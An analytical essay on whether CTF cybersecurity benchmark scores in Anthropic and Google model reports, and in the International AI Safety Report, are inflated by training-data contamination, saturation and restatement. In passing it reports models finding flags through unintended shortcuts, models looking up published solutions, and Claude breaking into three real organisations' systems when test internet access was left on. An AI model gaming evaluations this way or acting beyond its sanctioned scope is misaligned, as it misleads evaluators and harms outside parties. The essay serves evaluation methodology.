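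In the Cybench passages of the three 2025 cards, Anthropic does not discuss whether the model might have seen the solutions in training. It came closest with 3.7 Sonnet, when it described Cybench as public and said it did not consider the results "load-bearing" for its threat model. That was a sensible way to treat an exposed test, although Anthropic did not give exposure as the reason. The remark does not appear in the Claude 4 card, where Cybench counts toward the category scores.

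Anthropic later stopped relying on Cybench because of saturation, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Aiworld.eu quotes the Opus 4.6 card's description of Cybench as "no longer useful for tracking capability progression", and *Section 3* reports a similar remark about Mythos Preview. Saturation alone would leave Sonnet 4.5's score a fair measure of its skill in 2025, but if contamination let the model remember some of the solutions, the score was too high from the start.

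### What a perfect score can hide

A model that can work out all 35 challenges and a model that can work out 25 and remembers the other 10 would both score 100%. At lower scores, a tester can get some evidence of whether a model is remembering solutions by checking whether it fails more often on challenges that took people longer, or on those with no write-up online. At 100%, there are no failures to compare.

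A perfect score also hides differences in skill. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tied on Cybench, but *Section 3* reports that Mythos Preview had a success rate of 84.0% on a test of Firefox exploits, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6.

A saturated test is still a good starting point for one kind of memorization check. When Benkraouda and colleagues renamed challenges, models failed some that they had solved before, and chance could explain some of those failures. But Opus 4.6 solved its 35 challenges in nearly every attempt, so chance would be a poor explanation if it began to fail after Anthropic changed only the challenges' names and descriptions. Anthropic could run this check with little effort, and an unchanged score would make the original perfect score somewhat more convincing.

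### Applying the SWE-bench audit to CTF challenges

Anthropic did look for memorization in Mythos Preview's results on the coding test SWE-bench. *SWE-bench*, another page of the outside summary, describes two checks. In one, a Claude model estimates the probability that each bug repair came from memory. The other uses fixed rules to look for verbatim overlap. Anthropic concluded that contamination did not explain the model's improvement.

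According to the summary's page on contamination, the auditor compares the model's repair with the official one. Identical code or an unusual comment in the same place raises the probability of contamination. The auditor discounts any similarity that a competent programmer would produce anyway, such as changing the only line that could be wrong. According to the same page, Anthropic filters test material out of its training data but accepts that some will get through. Some CTF write-ups must get through too, because they are scattered across players' personal sites and hard to filter out completely.

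The method would need changes to work on CTF challenges. Comparing final answers would be useless, because every correct flag is identical to the official one. The auditor would have to compare the model's commands and programs with those in published write-ups. One challenge may have a dozen write-ups, and the model could have learned from any of them.

The auditor would also need to know which choices the challenge forces on a solver. On the online shop described earlier, almost everyone types the same fragment of query code into the login box, so a match with a write-up is weak evidence of memorization. In a binary exploitation challenge, the solver may have to send exactly 72 characters before the attack code. The program determines that number, but the solver can choose the characters. Matching a write-up's odd choice of filler, variable name or needless step would be much stronger evidence.

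Anthropic could test such an auditor on its private challenges by having it compare Claude's solutions with the challenge writers' own. As long as the writers' solutions had stayed out of the training data, any high probability of recall would be a false alarm. If the auditor gave high probabilities to 5% of solutions to private challenges and 25% of solutions to Cybench, recall would probably explain most of the difference, provided that the two sets gave solvers similar freedom in how to solve them.

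On a saturated test, the usual practice of removing flagged challenges would leave the score unchanged. If the auditor flags six of 35 solved challenges and Anthropic removes them, the score is 29 out of 29, still 100%. To disclose the contamination, Anthropic would have to report the number of flagged solutions or count them as unsolved, which would give 29 out of 35, or 83%. That figure might be too low, since the model might have been able to solve some of the six without remembering the solutions.

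Even a well-tested auditor would miss a model that had memorized the idea behind a solution but wrote its own code. This limitation also applies to SWE-bench but is more serious for CTFs, where the idea is often the hardest part. For example, once a solver knows that a cipher reuses a secret number, the program that exploits it may be routine to write.

### Challenges written for Anthropic

Irregular has identified itself as the "expert partners" mentioned in Anthropic's 3.7 Sonnet card. The clearest statement about secrecy in the three cards concerns that model's 13 binary exploitation challenges. Outside experts wrote them, and Anthropic described them as "guaranteed absent from training data", so the model could not have memorized their solutions, though it could still draw on general hacking knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five of the challenges, all easy, with up to 30 attempts at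 each.

The model did not necessarily find the flags in the intended way, though. In one challenge, it could not connect to the vulnerable server, so it wrote its own copy of the program to practise on. It then guessed that the real program was running on the same machine, searched the files and found the flag in plain text. It kept trying the intended attack before giving up and submitting that flag. Anthropic reviewed some of the transcripts for false successes but did not say whether it counted this one.

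The four reverse engineering challenges came from recent competitions, so solutions may have been public. The model solved none of them, so contamination did not raise that score. Anthropic described the cryptography and network challenges as custom-made but did not repeat the guarantee for them. It gave no specific source for the eight web challenges, of which the model solved seven.

A guarantee of this kind applies to the model that Anthropic tested and may not hold for its successors. These models are trained partly on data that Anthropic generates internally, and the transcript of a successful test contains a complete solution. Nothing suggests that Anthropic trained on such transcripts, but it did not repeat the guarantee in the cyber chapters for Claude 4 or Sonnet 4.5. A short statement that no test transcript had entered the training data would have been enough.

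The Sonnet 4.5 card has the most useful comparison, because Anthropic reported Cybench and the 23 private challenges side by side. The model did better than its predecessors on both sets, mostly through gains on medium and hard challenges. Success on the private set's expert challenges remained close to zero. Solutions to the private set should not have been online, so this is good evidence that at least some of the progress on Cybench was real. The comparison doesn't show how much recall contributed to the Cybench score, because the sets differ in difficulty and Anthropic gave the private results only as pass@1.

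Anthropic attributed Sonnet 4.5's results partly to "targeted enhancements" in finding flaws, patching them and basic penetration testing. It did not disclose whether this work used public CTF challenges, as CTF-Dojo does. In a separate post on the work, Anthropic wrote that new tests from outside developers help ensure it is "not simply teaching to our own tests". Cybench came from outside developers, but it was over a year old by then, and anyone could have trained on it.

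Anthropic did not mention internet access when it described the set-up of its CTF tests in the 2025 cards. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) later explained that most of Anthropic's cyber tests run without a connection, and that Anthropic tells the model so. But in three of Irregular's CTF scenarios, the connection was on by mistake, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 runs. The review could also have looked for downloaded write-ups, but Anthropic did not report whether any run contained one.

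### Tests built from real vulnerabilities

As Cybench scores approached 100%, Anthropic moved to tests based on flaws in real software. Each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks gives a model a program's code and a description of a known flaw, and the model must produce an input that crashes the program. *Section 3* gives pass@1 scores of 0.51 for Opus 4.5, 0.67 for Opus 4.6 and 0.83 for Mythos Preview, so the two models that tied on Cybench have different scores on CyberGym.

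CyberGym avoids saturation, at least for those models, but not contamination. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic described the flaws as "historical", meaning developers have already fixed them. The fix, the bug report and sometimes a crashing input may therefore all be public. Anthropic did not compare the dates of the flaws with the model's training cutoff.

CyberGym also records when an input crashes the repaired version of the program, meaning the model found a different flaw from the one described. In Anthropic's tests with 30 attempts, newer models did this less often. Anthropic attributes this to the models getting better at finding the described flaw. Remembering the original crash would have the same effect, since a model that already has the answer is less likely to find another flaw by accident. Comparing flaws from before and after the cutoff would help distinguish these explanations.

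ExploitBench goes further and requires a working attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran its models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw. The test measures 16 abilities, up to running any code the attacker likes. Mythos Preview reached that level on 21 of the 41. The only other model on the leaderboard to reach it did so on two, using its developer's own software.

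ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, takes some precautions against copied answers. It repeats the more advanced attacks with the program's memory arranged differently each time, so a memorized address fails. It also scans the transcripts for other forms of cheating. Neither measure would stop a model from using a remembered technique, and the flaws come from a public list of V8 exploits.

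The best evidence against recall is one of Mythos Preview's attacks, on a flaw from 2023. The published exploits for it worked only some of the time, while the model's worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the plan the model used with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had rejected it as too complex. He knew of no public information on the technique. Like o1-preview's shortcut, the attack is strong evidence that the model worked out one solution, but Lee and Brumley analysed only a few attempts in this depth.

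ExploitGym covers 898 patched flaws and creates a new flag for each run. In the two-hour test, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 through the intended flaw. Opus 4.6 captured 36, with 15 through the intended flaw. A report that gave only the flag count would overstate Opus 4.6's success at the intended task by more than a factor of two, with no contamination involved.

A few remembered solutions can matter more in these tests than in a CTF collection, because several tasks may share one flaw. *Section 3* reports that nearly all successful runs in the Firefox test, which uses 50 groups of crashes from work with Mozilla, relied on the same two bugs. Mythos Preview gained full control in 72.4% of runs, but in only 4.4% without those bugs. There is no evidence that the model remembered them, but if it had, two solutions would have accounted for almost the whole result.

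SCONE-bench has the most direct protection against contamination of any test Anthropic describes in these documents. It measures how much money a model can steal in a simulation from flawed smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues limited the test to 12 exploits reported after January 1, 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff of any model they tested. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, for a total of $35 million, and the next best model's total was $20 million. Twelve contracts are a small sample, and a few valuable ones can make up most of the dollar total. The set will also lose its protection quickly, because Anthropic published it with the results. Still, SCONE-bench shows that Anthropic can select tasks by training cutoff and state the date. Doing this for its CTF tests would have made their scores much easier to interpret.

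By September 2026, Anthropic was highlighting ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox test in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* reports that Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, found 14.4% more vulnerabilities than Mythos 5.1 in an internal test. A private test may be better protected than Cybench, but readers can't tell from the percentage alone how many vulnerabilities there were, where they came from or whether anyone had already published them.

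## Checking what Google's reports disclose

Google has tested its Gemini models on public CTF challenges, its own set, and private challenges from a security company. In two documents from 2025, it reported results for each set separately, so readers can compare one model's results on public and private challenges. The comparison is much more informative about the challenges' difficulty than about contamination.

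The tests go back to the first Gemini models. According to *Gemini* (2023), their technical report, the strongest versions solved some entry-level challenges, but all of them struggled when a challenge required long exploration or planning. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) adds that Gemini Ultra 1.0 only slightly outperformed an open model from Salesforce on InterCode-CTF, a public benchmark.

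### Public challenges and an "in-house" set

InterCode-CTF was still in use in 2025, as the easiest of three older sets. The table combines results from Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which covers a version that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. A challenge counts as solved if at least one attempt captures the flag. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 5 to 30 attempts per challenge, and Deep Think had 10 or 20.

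| Set | Google's label | Source | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Deep Think, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | Easy (college student) | Public benchmark | 74 of 76 | 73 of 76 |
| In-house set | Medium (graduate student) | Google | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| HackTheBox | Hard (experienced professional) | Commercial training platform | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 |

Google's labels are on a different scale from OpenAI's similar-sounding high-school, collegiate and professional tiers. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) describes InterCode-CTF as high-school level, while Google puts it at the level of a college student. InterCode-CTF came out in August 2023, well before both models' January 2025 cutoff. Google did not date the HackTheBox challenges or say how many have public write-ups.

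Anyone could download the second set by August 2025, although the phrase "in-house" suggests that nobody outside Google had seen it. In the Deep Think card, Google DeepMind linked its description of the set to a copy in Inspect Evals, the public collection that also includes a version of Cybench. Neither document gives the date the challenges went online. If that was before January 2025, both models could have trained on them.

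Comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on public and in-house challenges does not give a reliable estimate of contamination, because the challenge sets must differ greatly in difficulty. The model solved 97.4% of the InterCode-CTF challenges, which are public, and 84.6% of the in-house ones. If the two sets were equally difficult and the in-house set was clean, contamination would account for the 13-point gap. But the model solved only 7.7% of the HackTheBox challenges, which are also public, so the same calculation would put the effect of contamination at −77 points, and remembering solutions would not lower a score that much.

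The 13-point gap is therefore consistent with almost any amount of contamination. If a model with no memory of either set would score 97% on InterCode-CTF and 85% in-house, contamination added nothing. If it would score only 87% on InterCode-CTF, contamination added about 10 points. If the model had also memorized some in-house solutions, the gap would understate how much contamination raised the InterCode-CTF score.

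Deep Think's results make the 13-point reading even less plausible. Its gap was −4 points, although it had the same training cutoff as Gemini 2.5 Pro and was probably trained on much the same web pages. The change came from two more successes on the in-house set and one fewer on InterCode-CTF.

### Who wrote the 50 private challenges

Google's more important scores come from a private benchmark. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues introduced it in spring 2025 in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They object to ordinary CTF scores because a high score in reverse engineering, for example, doesn't help a company decide which defences to strengthen. They wanted a test that covers every phase of an attack.

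The framework divides an attack into seven phases. The attacker researches the target, prepares malicious tools, delivers them, exploits a weakness, installs a lasting foothold, controls the compromised machines remotely, and steals data or does damage. The team examined over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware. They looked for bottlenecks, the phases that require the most time, effort or expertise from attackers, and matched challenges to those phases.

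The resulting 50 challenges cover vulnerability exploitation, evasion of security software and attacks on simulated networks, the same three areas as Irregular's tests for OpenAI.

Google's descriptions of where these challenges came from are not quite consistent. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the team wrote that it had developed 50 "bespoke" challenges with outside organisations. It said the challenges were new and "do not risk benchmark contamination". On Google DeepMind's website in April, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) wrote in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that they "created" the benchmark, and did not mention an outside developer.

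In a revised version of the paper, Rodriguez and colleagues attributed all 50 challenges to Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and said they came from its "library of withheld CTFs". They also softened the claim about contamination, saying that the challenges "mitigate the risk" of it because they are not public.

The revised wording is better, because solutions to private challenges can still become public. "Withheld" is also more informative than "new", since a company can withhold a challenge for years. Google gives no dates for the 50 challenges. Some readers will still find the stronger claim, because Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro links to the first version.

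The first version, unlike the revised one, says that only 32 of the 50 challenges are distinct samples and that the other 18 are variants of them. A model that solves one challenge will probably do well on its variants, so the scores rest on fewer independent problems than the totals suggest. A leaked solution could also help with several challenges.

The two versions also report different scores for the same model, an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash. The first version lists 12 challenges solved and the revised one lists 11, with two fewer easy challenges and one more hard one. The revised count is probably better to quote, because the first version lists 6 of 8 easy challenges as solved but gives the success rate on them as 50%, which matches the revised figure of 4 of 8.

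The first version shows how much repeated attempts raise a score. The model succeeded in 209 of 1,270 runs, or 16%, but solved 24% of the challenges at least once. Google's later reports give only the share of challenges solved at least once.

### Following the private set through later reports

The 50 challenges consist of 2 trivial "strawman" tasks and 48 others, of which 8 are easy, 28 medium and 12 hard. In the Gemini 2.5 report, Google described a "key skills" benchmark of 48 challenges from "an external vendor", with the same numbers at each level, and cited the framework paper. This is almost certainly the same set without the strawman tasks, though the skills have new names (reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security, which means staying hidden).

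| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Attempts per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental (revised paper) | 4 of 8 | 4 of 28 | 1 of 12 | 10–30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 | 30–50 |
| Deep Think, August 2025 | 6 of 8 | 17 of 28 | 4 of 12 | 32–50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | No count in text | No count in text | 11 of 12 | 75 |

The attempts in the first row come from Google's later reports on the same model. The rows are also not strictly comparable because Google DeepMind made a few challenges more realistic before testing Deep Think, which made them harder and lowered older models' scores. This may be why Deep Think solved fewer hard challenges than Gemini 2.5 Pro had in June.

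With this private set, there is a better comparison to make than the one with the in-house challenges. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 86 of the 102 older challenges (84%) but only 27 of the 48 private ones (56%). The 28-point gap looks like contamination until the results are split by difficulty:

| Google's label | Older sets | Private set | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 88% | +10 |
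| Medium | 85% | 50% | +35 |
| Hard | 8% | 50% | −42 |

Three-quarters of the older challenges are easy, compared with one-sixth of the private ones. To remove the effect of this mix, apply the older sets' success rates to the private set's 8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard challenges:

8 × 97.4% + 28 × 84.6% + 12 × 7.7% ≈ 32.4 challenges, or 67.5% of 48.

The gap falls from 28 points to 11, so differences in the mix of labels account for more than half of the original gap. The remaining 11 points come mostly from the medium level, where the older set is the in-house one. At the easy level, the difference is about one challenge, since each of the eight private challenges is worth 12.5 points.

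Among challenges labeled "hard", the model did far better on private ones than on HackTheBox ones, which is the opposite of what contamination would lead us to expect, since HackTheBox solutions are widely available. "Hard" evidently means different things in the two sets. The number of attempts may also have contributed, since the model had at least 30 at each private challenge and at most 30 at each HackTheBox challenge.

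None of this rules out contamination of InterCode-CTF, but measuring it would take private challenges of matched difficulty.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the web search tool

Google DeepMind retired the three older sets in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) because they added little to the key skills benchmark. This removed the most exposed challenges from its risk assessment, but it also removed the public scores that readers would need to repeat this comparison with the private ones.

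Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard private challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google DeepMind cautioned that the results were not directly comparable, because the new model had higher step limits and additional tools, including a custom web search tool.

Web search is less of a problem here than it was for OpenAI's deep research, because private challenges should have no write-ups to find. But some tasks involve writing an exploit for a known vulnerability, and the model might find a published exploit to adapt. A real attacker could do that too, so it would not count as contamination under OpenAI's general principle, but it would change what the score measures, since adapting an exploit is usually easier than writing one.

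A more direct leak is possible because Irregular tests models for several developers. If Google's set included NAS-Proxy, the Irregular challenge whose solution OpenAI published in August 2025, Gemini 3 Pro could have found that solution online. There is no evidence that it did, and Google does not disclose whether its challenges overlap with those Irregular uses elsewhere. A review of the model's searches would show whether it found the solution, but Google DeepMind did not report one.

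It did review transcripts for other problems, checking samples for 12 kinds of failure, including errors in the test environment, and looking for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. These checks mainly catch problems that make scores too low, whereas contamination makes them too high.

Google DeepMind also disclosed that the model used unintended shortcuts on two of the 11 challenges it solved. Its experts read the transcripts, judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both. Excluding them would lower the score to 9 of 12, still well above the earlier models' 6.

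The table lists what Google disclosed about the private challenges in each document.

| Document | Source | Age of challenges | Internet access | Contamination or memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework paper, first version | Developed with outside organisations | "New", no dates | Shell tool, no statement on access | "Do not risk benchmark contamination" |
| Framework paper, revised | Pattern Labs' withheld library | No dates | Shell tool, no statement on access | Privacy "mitigates" the risk |
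| Gemini 2.5 report | "An external vendor" | No dates | Bash and Python, no statement on access | No statement or check |
| Deep Think card | "An external vendor" | No dates | No statement | No statement; transcript spot checks for invalid results |
| Gemini 3 Pro report | "Developed with a third party" | No dates | Web search | No statement or check |

Google left two machine-learning tasks out of its Gemini 2.5 testing because they needed internet access, which it did not allow for security reasons. This is poor evidence that the Gemini 2.5 CTF tests were offline, because Google left out the same two tasks for Gemini 3 Pro, whose CTF tests included web search.

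### What readers lose when challenges are private

Private challenges are the best protection against models remembering or looking up solutions, and Google was right to base its main cyber assessment on them. However, outsiders cannot check whether a challenge works, whether its label is fair, or whether a better test set-up would raise the score.

InterCode-CTF shows how useful such checks can be. Google DeepMind researchers reported 29% on it in 2024. Later that year, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* reported 95% with straightforward prompts and a simple agent design, and concluded that earlier tests had missed much of what models could do. Newer models may explain part of the increase. Still, showing that the earlier tests fell short required having the challenges. CAISI likewise found the misplaced flag in Cybench by running the benchmark itself.

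Outsiders can't do the same for Google's private set. Rodriguez and colleagues assigned the difficulty levels by expert judgment and by comparison with public tasks. They list human expert baselines among the benchmark's components, but Google does not give human success rates or solving times next to its models' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved exactly half of the medium challenges and half of the hard ones. Readers can't tell whether this is because the model's strengths differ from people's or because some labels are wrong.

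This matters most for a newer private set, which Google DeepMind used to decide that Gemini 3 Pro was not too dangerous to release. The company's safety framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Each level has a lower alert threshold that serves as an early warning. The 11 hard challenges put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold for cyberattacks. But it solved none of the 13 harder challenges in the newer set, which simulate complete attacks, and Google DeepMind took this as confirmation that it was below the critical level.

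Contamination can't have inflated a score of zero, but the score could understate the model's ability if challenges were broken or tests stopped too early. Google DeepMind's spot checks reduce this risk, but the company did not report that people had solved the 13 challenges, or how far the model got in each. A model that completes three of an attack's four stages scores the same as one that fails at the start. The sample is also small enough that a model able to solve a fifth of such challenges would fail all 13 about 5% of the time.

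Secrecy keeps the 13 challenges usable for later models, which is a good reason not to publish them yet, but it doesn't make Google's score on them more credible. Instead of publishing them, Google could let an independent body such as AISI run them and report whether they work. It could also publish human solving times and the year each challenge was written, without revealing any solutions.

The older private challenges, by contrast, have little left to measure, since 11 of the 12 hard ones have been solved. Publishing a few would let outsiders judge the labels and the two disputed shortcuts. Irregular might object, because it may still use the challenges to test other developers' models. This is a drawback of relying on one supplier, and another is that a single leak could affect several companies' scores.

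Google has since published less detail about at least one model. The blogger thezvi complains in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) only briefly summarizes the safety-framework tests. Google DeepMind's *frontier safety* page, which includes the April 2026 update to its framework, lists a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro. A score without a list of challenge sets, tools and attempts would be harder to judge than any of the 2025 results, even if every challenge were private.

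### A contamination-free test that is not a CTF

Google's most confident recent statement about contamination concerns a test other than capture-the-flag. In *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Popa and Flynn (July 2026) announced a small Google model tuned to find and repair software flaws. They tested it on the system that scans changes to Chrome's code. Popa and Flynn wrote that the test was free of contamination for both Gemini and competing models because the flaws "were not publicly disclosed".

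The model had to find flaws in real code, with no hidden flag to capture, so this is not a CTF result. A high score shows skill at spotting weaknesses, which is only part of what a CTF challenge usually requires, and it provides no evidence that Google's CTF scores are free of contamination.

The claim is reasonable for competing models, which could not have trained on descriptions that Google had never released. It needs more support for Gemini, because Google had the undisclosed information. Popa and Flynn describe using Google's vulnerability records to help teach its models, but do not say whether Google kept the Chrome test's flaws out of that material. They also do not give dates or the number of flaws. A short statement that the test flaws were absent from all of Gemini's training data would have provided that support. The test will also lose its protection against contamination once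 Google discloses the flaws.

Google made no such claim for the other tests in the post. One was CyberGym, which uses known flaws whose fixes may be public. For that test, Google's agent could call the model up to five times before producing a final report, and the competitors' scores came from their own developers. The model also found 55 confirmed issues in Chrome's V8 engine, compared with 47 for the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. No model could have remembered those issues if they were unknown before the test, but the post does not specify whether they were.

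## Tracing and restating a CTF score in other publications

System cards are long and technical, so most readers probably see a CTF score in a summary or a news story. One of the most influential summaries is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI for policymakers. World leaders mandated it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise its writers.

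The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, January 2025) repeated a score from OpenAI's high-school tier. No tiered score appears in the cyber sections of a short October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), or the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026).

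The table compares the main CTF results in the two full editions with their originals.

| Restated result | Model version | Level | Attempts | Internet access | Contamination caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025: OpenAI's score, 20% to 43% | Not named beside the score | Kept | Lost | None in the original | Original has only a footnote on public solution guides |
| January 2025: Cybench, 10% to 17.5% | Kept | Lost | Not given | Not given | None beside the score |
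| February 2026: Claude's results in two contests | Lost ("one AI system") | Kept | Not given | Not given | Hardly needed, because the challenges were new |

### The January 2025 edition

The OpenAI score appears in the caption to a chart of how well models find and exploit security flaws. The caption cites the OpenAI o1 System Card, but OpenAI published two documents under that title. The January edition cites the document from 17 September 2024, which covers o1-preview and o1-mini, and the October update cites the one from 5 December, which covers the finished o1. The 43% matches the final o1-preview's score in the September document. The December document gives 50% for the same model on the same tier because OpenAI had changed its methodology.

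The 20% is presumably GPT-4o's score, which was 19% in its own card. The difference could come from rounding or from a rerun.

The caption describes the test as OpenAI's "internal" evaluations. OpenAI ran the test itself, but it took the challenges from hacking competitions, and at least some of the challenges had published solution guides. A reader could easily take "internal" to mean that nobody outside OpenAI had seen the challenges, which would make contamination seem unlikely. Google's "in-house" causes the same confusion.

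The choice of tier also matters because the high-school set played no part in OpenAI's risk evaluations. The caption adds that models still struggle with more complex tasks, though "Neither model solved a collegiate challenge" would have been more precise and just as short.

For Cybench, the caption gives "vulnerability detection rates" of 10% for Claude 3 Opus and 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cybench counts solved challenges, so these figures correspond to 4 and 7 of its 40. Detecting a vulnerability is only part of solving most challenges, and a model that finds the flag in a write-up can solve one without detecting any vulnerability. The new label hides this effect of contamination.

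Elsewhere in the section, Bengio and colleagues restate a Cybench result much better. They write that models without guidance could not solve challenges that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. Readers can understand that limit without knowing about tiers, and if models had remembered any solutions, their limit without that memory would have been even lower. Bengio and colleagues also report, without percentages, that Gemini 1.5 made no gains on Google's CTF benchmarks.

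The publication clearly explains training-data contamination a few pages after the chart. Cyber benchmarks can overstate performance because the challenges often come from platforms such as GitHub, and models may have seen the code, tutorials or solutions in training. This applies directly to the Cybench scores and probably to OpenAI's, but the publication does not connect it to either. Because the warning is separate from the chart, a policymaker who copies the chart into a presentation will omit it.

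### The October 2025 update

In the update, Bengio and colleagues rely on other cyber evidence. They cite a forecast from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will almost certainly make cyberattacks more effective by 2027. They also report results from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which AI systems search real software for flaws and repair them. According to the update, one system found 77% of the synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 61%, across 54 million lines of code.

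The organisers inserted the synthetic flaws for the contest, so there should have been no public reports of them to memorize. This evidence is therefore less exposed to contamination than a score on old CTF challenges, although the surrounding software may have been well represented in the systems' training data.

The update discusses contamination only for general and coding tests. It cites a study in which models' answers on SWE-bench Verified had up to 35% verbatim overlap with the benchmark, compared with 18% on similar coding tasks. Omitting the cyber figures did little harm, since the main cyber figure came from a new contest.

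Another of the update's cyber claims is harder to trace. The update cites six references for the single statement that AI systems can find and patch software flaws and "compete with top human teams in hacking competitions". They include a benchmark of real web vulnerabilities, a 2024 government update on model testing and a 2021 survey of AI-based threats, which cannot show how models from 2025 compare with human teams. A reader has to open several of the six to learn which ones support the comparison and under what conditions the models competed.

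The update also cites OpenAI's deep research card, but only as evidence that AI can produce literature reviews. That card has the most detailed contamination analysis of any CTF result in OpenAI's cards.

### The February 2026 edition

In the February edition, Bengio and colleagues write that one AI system placed in the top 3% in picoCTF, a "high school-level" contest, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a "professional-level" one. The system was Anthropic's Claude, which came 297th of 10,460 in picoCTF, so the top 3% figure is correct.

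The comparison, however, uses a ranking for picoCTF and a count of solved challenges for PlaidCTF. Claude's share of challenges solved fell from 78% to 0%, while its ranking fell from the top 3% to a tie with the roughly 70% of PlaidCTF teams that also solved nothing. Both measures show that Claude struggled with hard challenges, but the ranking makes its failure look much more ordinary.

The word "professional" is more confusing because OpenAI and the February edition use it differently. OpenAI's label is an expert's judgement of individual challenges, while the February edition uses the word for a whole contest. The February edition also describes Cybench as professional-level in a chart of benchmark scores on the next page. Claude failed in PlaidCTF in April 2025, the same month that OpenAI reported a score of 59% for o3 on its professional tier. Someone who read both might conclude that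 o3 was far ahead of Claude, or that one of the results was wrong.

Bengio and colleagues present the contest results alongside warnings about realism, including that most evaluations test isolated skills instead of complete attacks. They mention contamination only later, in a list of evidence gaps, where they write that benchmarks can overstate performance if a model was inadvertently trained on the test data. They cite a 2024 study of closed-source language models in general and do not apply this caveat to the Cybench scores in their own chart. In late 2025, CAISI reported that models had looked up Cybench solutions, though perhaps too late for the edition to include it.

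### How a result changes as people repeat it

Bengio and colleagues describe the DARPA result in two ways in the February edition. In the body, they specify that the 77% refers to vulnerabilities the organisers had introduced. In the key points at the start of the section, they refer to 77% of vulnerabilities "in real software" and add that the result put the AI agent in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams.

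The body contains no such ranking, and it describes a final where the competitors used AI systems. The ranking may come from a different contest. The edition also cites Palisade Research's work on events where AI agents played against human teams.

The edition came out on 3 February. The next day, a summary with the same title, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), listed "AI agents reaching the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions" among its critical findings. The original result was for one agent in one contest, but the summary's wording implies several of each. This change did not involve contamination, but a caveat about contamination could be lost in the same kind of restatement.

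Headlines also lose qualifiers. The Decoder's headline *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* is true of typical teams but misleading about the strongest. In one of the Palisade events the article covers, most of the AI agents solved more tasks than most human teams, and faster, but the article notes that the very best human teams kept pace.

The press reported Anthropic's contest results before Anthropic published its own account. On 5 August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reported that Claude was outperforming nearly all its human competitors in "basic hacking competitions". A day later, Çıtak's *Claude AI ranks in top 3% at student hacking contest* (2025) repeated the story on the technology site Dataconomy. Both articles kept the most important qualifier, the level of the contests, and no warning about published solutions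 was needed because the contests were live.

Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025), published four days after the Axios story, gives a more modest summary, saying that Claude often placed in the top 25% but lagged behind the best human teams on the toughest challenges. Dataconomy's "top 3%" is accurate for picoCTF, but that was one of Claude's best results.

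Çıtak also reports that Claude solved 16 of 20 challenges in 20 minutes in one contest, "placing near the top". This appears to be the HackTheBox event, where Claude went on to solve 19 challenges and came fourth among the eight AI teams, according to Anthropic. If so, "near the top" describes an early standing rather than Claude's final place among the AI teams.

News outlets also can't pass on information that the developer left out. Axios and Digital Watch repeated the December 2025 scores without a tier. To add one, a journalist would have had to go back to the separate system cards, and still would not have learned how old the challenges were.

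### How much a short restatement can leave out

The February edition has good reason to be brief. It covers subjects from labour markets to biological weapons, and its cyber section alone cites well over 50 works. If it had described the attempts, tools and internet access behind every figure, few policymakers would have finished the section. They mostly need to know whether models are getting better at hacking, and that doesn't depend on any one percentage, because results from live contests, planted flaws and old challenges all suggest that they are.

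A general warning about contamination is also more efficient than repeating the caveat beside every number, because readers soon stop noticing a warning that appears everywhere.

Contamination does not affect every score equally. In the February edition, the Cybench scores come from challenges that have been public since 2024 at the latest, many with write-ups online. The picoCTF challenges and DARPA's planted flaws were new. A reader who has only the general warning can't tell which scores it affects, and will either distrust the good evidence or trust the weak evidence.

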